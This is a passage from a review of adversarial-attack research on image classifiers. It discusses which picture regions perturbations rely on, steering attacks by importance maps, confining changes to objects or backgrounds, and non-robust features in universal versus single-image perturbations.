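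Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, address this with Shapley values, from game theory. They allow an attack to change only certain regions and measure how large a perturbation it then needs. A region's Shapley value is the average reduction in that size when the region becomes available, taken over all combinations of other regions that might already be available. To make an attack possible when no region is available, they surround the image with a narrow border that the attack can always change.

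Suppose an attack needs a perturbation of length 10 if it can change only the border, 8 if it can change the border and the sky, 4 if it can change the border and a bird's head, and 3 if it can change all three. Adding the head shortens the perturbation by 6 if the head is added before the sky and by 5 if it is added after, so the head's value is the average, 5.5. Adding the sky shortens it by 2 if the sky is added first and by 1 if it is added second, so the sky's value is 1.5. The two values add up to the total reduction of 7.

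In the paper's example photograph, the bird's head and neck had high values. The regions that mattered to L2 attacks were similar to those that mattered to L-infinity attacks, although the perturbations looked very different. So an attack can depend on a few regions while changing every pixel. The norm-bounded attacks in the ImageNet experiment may have relied on much the same regions as FPGAP, even though their changes were more widespread.

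Wang, Lin and colleagues also grouped perturbed pixels that acted together. Robustly trained networks had more of these groups in the foreground than ordinary networks, and more groups that mainly lowered the true label's score. This agrees with the evidence that the gradients of robust networks follow visible objects. The difference also means that results from robust networks may overstate how much an attack on an ordinary network depends on the object.

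### Moving a fixed amount of change

The main comparison in *Don't Waste the Noise* covered ten robustly trained networks. With the same total budget, the standard attacks put 10.6% to 11.3% of their change in the most important tenth of locations, while the steered attack put 19% to 30% there. The steered attack had a higher success rate than the best standard attack on all ten networks, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points.

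Steering rewards changes at locations of above-average importance and penalises changes elsewhere. To test whether the importance map mattered or any uneven distribution would help, the researchers also steered by randomly shuffled, inverted and smoothed maps. The table gives the success rate on one network per dataset, with the share of the change in the top tenth of locations in brackets.

| Map used for steering | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
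|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% (10.7%) | 23.9% (10.7%) | 24.0% (10.5%) |
| Random | 14.2% (13.7%) | 28.2% (13.4%) | 29.2% (13.6%) |
| Inverted | 14.5% (8.2%) | 25.9% (9.3%) | 23.4% (10.4%) |
| Smoothed | 17.6% (24.7%) | 34.4% (20.9%) | 36.2% (18.0%) |
| Original | 19.6% (29.1%) | 37.9% (24.7%) | 36.8% (19.0%) |

The random map produced between 31% and 43% of the full gain, so a good part of the benefit came from distributing the change unevenly. On CIFAR-10, the inverted map, which steers change away from the important locations, helped about as much as the random one. The inverted map did not help on ImageNet, but it barely moved any change out of the top tenth there, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of doing so. The true map did better than the random one on every dataset. Smoothing the true map preserved most of the gain, which suggests that the attack doesn't need to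 change a few exact pixels.

This experiment measured importance by the size of the input gradient on the original picture. The result therefore shows that changes work better where the output responds more to small changes, which is close to what a gradient measures. It doesn't show that the same holds for regions highlighted by Grad-CAM++.

The standard attacks were also poorly suited to this budget, which allowed an average change of 4 grey levels per value and about 12 at any one location. Under the straight-line approximation, the best step changes the third of the values with the largest gradients by the full 12, which would put roughly 30% of the change in the most important tenth of locations. The standard attacks were far from this, so steering may have partly corrected a weakness in how they searched. Without steering, an attack designed for limits on total change succeeded on 69.0%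 of ImageNet pictures against one network, compared with 36.0% for the steered attack.

Steering too strongly lowered the attack's success rate. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from a peak of 20.6% to 14.7% at the strongest setting, although the share in the top tenth kept rising. On ImageNet, the success rate fell from a peak of 43.0% to 41.0%. This is likely because the steering term rewards any large change at an important location, whether or not the change moves the loss in the right direction.

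Steering also lowered the average SSIM, to about 0.955 on CIFAR-10 (compared with 0.980 to 0.982 for the standard attacks) and 0.937 on ImageNet (compared with 0.946 to 0.950). Some decline was expected because SSIM depends on squared changes. Changing every value by 4 levels gives a mean squared change of 16, while changing a third of them by 12 gives 48, even though the total change is the same. Under an SSIM limit, an attack this concentrated would have to make a smaller total change, and nobody has tested whether concentrating the changes would still help it fool the classifier.

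### Confining the attack to the object

Other researchers keep an attack inside the object from the start and measure how often it still works. In *Saliency Attack*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) used separate software to find the part of a picture that stands out to viewers, so the region didn't depend on the attacked network. They also ran the attack only outside that region. *Object-Attentional Untargeted Adversarial Attack* doesn't include that second test, but reports success with and without the restriction.

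*ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to redraw the object, which allows larger and more visible changes than the other attacks. The paper compared its object mask with a random one, and also tested DiffAttack, an earlier generator-based method, with and without a mask.

| Attack and network | Whole picture | Object or salient region | Comparison region |
|---|---|---|---|
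| Saliency Attack, Inception v3 | 95.5% | 93.6% | 78.2% (outside the salient region) |
| Object-attentional attack, VGG-16 | 97.4% | 97.5% | |
| ObjectAdv, ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 84.6% (random mask) |
| DiffAttack, ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 92.1% | |
| DiffAttack, vision transformer | 95.3% | 85.2% | |

Changes on the object are usually enough to fool the classifier, but they may not be necessary, since Dai and colleagues' attack still succeeded on 78.2% of pictures without touching the salient region. Outside that region, the attack needed about 3,130 queries to the network on average, compared with 1,960 inside it, and changed 6.5% of the pixels instead of 3.8%. It was less efficient outside even though it had more room there, as the salient region covered only about a third of the picture, judging by an attack that filled it.

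The comparison with random masks is weaker evidence. ObjectAdv's success rate ranged from 90.3% to 99.2% depending on how the researchers located the object, and that difference is larger than the one between the least successful object mask and the random mask. The random mask may also have covered part of the object.

The object-attentional attack gives a rough estimate of how useful background pixels are. It picks pixels at random from the permitted area and keeps each change that lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label. If the object filled half the picture and background pixels were useless, confining the search to the object should roughly halve the number of queries. On VGG-16, the restriction reduced the average number of queries by 9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and by 19% on pictures of objects that the object-finding software was trained to recognise. Object pixels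 seem to have been more useful on average, but not by a large factor.

Confining changes to the object can reduce an attack's success rate much more when the attacker also wants to fool other networks. Pictures that DiffAttack made to fool a ResNet-50 also fooled a VGG-19 in 75.6% of cases, but in only 47.3% when a mask confined the changes to the object. Against a vision transformer, the rate fell from 51.2% to 27.1%. The masked pictures were also less distorted, so the drop may come from the smaller distortion as well as from its location.

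One of Dai and colleagues' comparison attacks includes SSIM in its loss but has no access to the network's gradient. It changed about a fifth of the pixels, and they describe its perturbations as global and irregular. This fits the view that SSIM alone does not concentrate changes on the object, although an attack without gradients also has less information about where to make them.

### Fooling a classifier from the background

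When an attack may change only a few pixels, changing the background seems far less effective than changing the foreground. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021), confining such attacks to the foreground of ImageNet pictures reduced their success by an average of 5.86%, while confining them to the background reduced it by 58.04%. But *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) describes a PGD attack that changed only the pixels outside a box around the object. In all nine pictures tried, it pushed the correct label out of Inception v3's ten most likely answers. Nine pictures is a small sample, and some boxes left part of the object outside, but those stray pixels are unlikely to explain all nine results.

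The two results are compatible because the first attack depends on the few most effective pixels, while the second adds up small effects across many pixels. Suppose an image has 20 object pixels, each with a gradient of 3, and 80 background pixels, each with a gradient of 1. The table gives the largest rise in loss under the linear approximation.

| Limit | Object only | Background only | Whole picture |
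|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, changed by 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| L2 limit of 1 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| L-infinity limit of 1 | 60 | 80 | 140 |

Each object pixel matters three times as much as a background pixel, but under the L-infinity limit the background contributes more in total. The region that does most to fool the classifier therefore depends on both the limit and the classifier. High success rates can also hide a large difference between regions. If a rise of 8 is enough to change the label, the L2 attack succeeds by changing either region alone, even though changing the object can produce a 50% larger rise than changing the background.

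The size of the permitted area matters too. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) confined three attacks on Inception v3 to the middle of 50 ImageNet pictures. They say the smallest mask left 25% of the pixels open to change, but the average change made by FGSM fell by 94%. Since FGSM changes every permitted pixel by the same amount, the permitted area must have been about 6% of the picture, with sides a quarter as long as the picture's. Within that area, PGD succeeded on 36% of the pictures and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 72%, compared with 100% and 82% when they could change the whole picture. Changing a small central area is therefore often enough to fool the classifier. The central masks probably covered part of the object in most photographs, but without masks of equal size elsewhere, the experiment can't show whether the attacks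 had to change the object.

One result contradicts the idea that a perceptual limit sends changes to the object. In *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021), an attack limited by LPIPS, a distance between pictures based on a neural network's activations, put more of its change in the background relative to the foreground than an attack penalised by L2 length did. Elliott and colleagues found the opposite tendency with their own penalty on activations, but their results depended heavily on which layers they penalised. The findings may differ because LPIPS weights the layers differently.

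### Location and content

A perturbation on a dog's face could add a faint pattern that the network associates with cats while leaving the ears, eyes and muzzle looking exactly the same to a person. So we can know that an attack changes the regions a classifier uses without knowing what it does there.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that such faint patterns can be real evidence about the label. They call any property of a picture that correlates with the correct label a useful feature. A useful feature is robust if it remains useful when an attacker makes small changes to the picture, and non-robust if those changes can destroy or reverse the correlation. A non-robust feature may help a network classify ordinary photographs even though people can't see it.

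In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) repeated the main experiment behind this proposal on ten broad classes of ImageNet pictures. They perturbed each picture towards a randomly chosen class and relabelled it as that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "bird". To a person, the new labels matched the pictures only by chance. A new network trained on these pictures still classified up to 74.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also applies to real birds and dogs.

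One objection to this reading is that the perturbations may also have shifted robust features slightly, for instance by strengthening the outline of a wing. The new network might then have learned from those features, which is called robust feature leakage. Park and colleagues accept that this could happen and tried to bound it. Leakage would change what the perturbations contain, but the label would still depend on differences too faint for people to notice.

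Park and colleagues mainly studied universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many pictures. When they increased the contrast of these patterns, they could see dog and cat heads, birds and the outlines of cars. They cut 64 random patches, each 80 by 80 pixels, from a pattern and tested each patch alone. The patches that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target class, even after the researchers scaled the L2 patches to equal length. Perturbations made for a single picture had no recognisable patches.

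So an attack can change a picture in a meaningful place and with meaningful content, but perturbations made for single pictures, such as FPGAP's, generally lack recognisable content. The universal patterns had recognisable content because they had to work on many pictures, much like the class features that Akhtar and colleagues obtained by averaging over pictures. The patterns had only ordinary L2 or L-infinity limits, so this content did not require a limit on structural similarity.

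The patterns people could recognise in universal perturbations were less useful for predicting labels than whatever the single-picture perturbations contained. A network trained on pictures with universal perturbations reached 23.2% accuracy on the ordinary test set, compared with 74.5% for single-picture perturbations. In another series, accuracy fell to 34.3% when each perturbation had to work on 16 pictures and to 19.1% when it had to work on 256.

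Park and colleagues also moved finished perturbations sideways and up or down. A perturbation made for one picture produced its target label no more often than chance once they had moved it by more than eight pixels, while universal perturbations kept part of their effect. If a perturbation made for a 224-pixel-wide photograph of a dog were shifted by ten pixels, most of the changes on the dog's face would still be there, and overlap with a coarse heat map would give nearly the same precision as before, but the attack would no longer work. Perturbations made for single pictures therefore needed the right pattern in almost exactly the right place, not just changes in the right region.

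The pixel changes look meaningless, but they may have meaningful effects inside the network. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* matched a ResNet's feature maps to concepts that people had labelled in pictures, such as colours, parts and objects. The maps that PGD disturbed most were more likely than randomly chosen ones to match a concept, especially in the deeper layers. When an attack made the network classify a table lamp as a "studio couch", maps for lamps became less active and those for sofas more active.

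The researchers then silenced ten of the most disturbed maps that matched a concept. Accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack rose from 41.7% to 60.1%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 78.2% to 75.9%. Silencing ten random maps instead left accuracy under attack at 40.5%. This preliminary test suggests that the attack worked partly by changing how strongly the network responded to things people can name, even though no sofa was visible in the picture.
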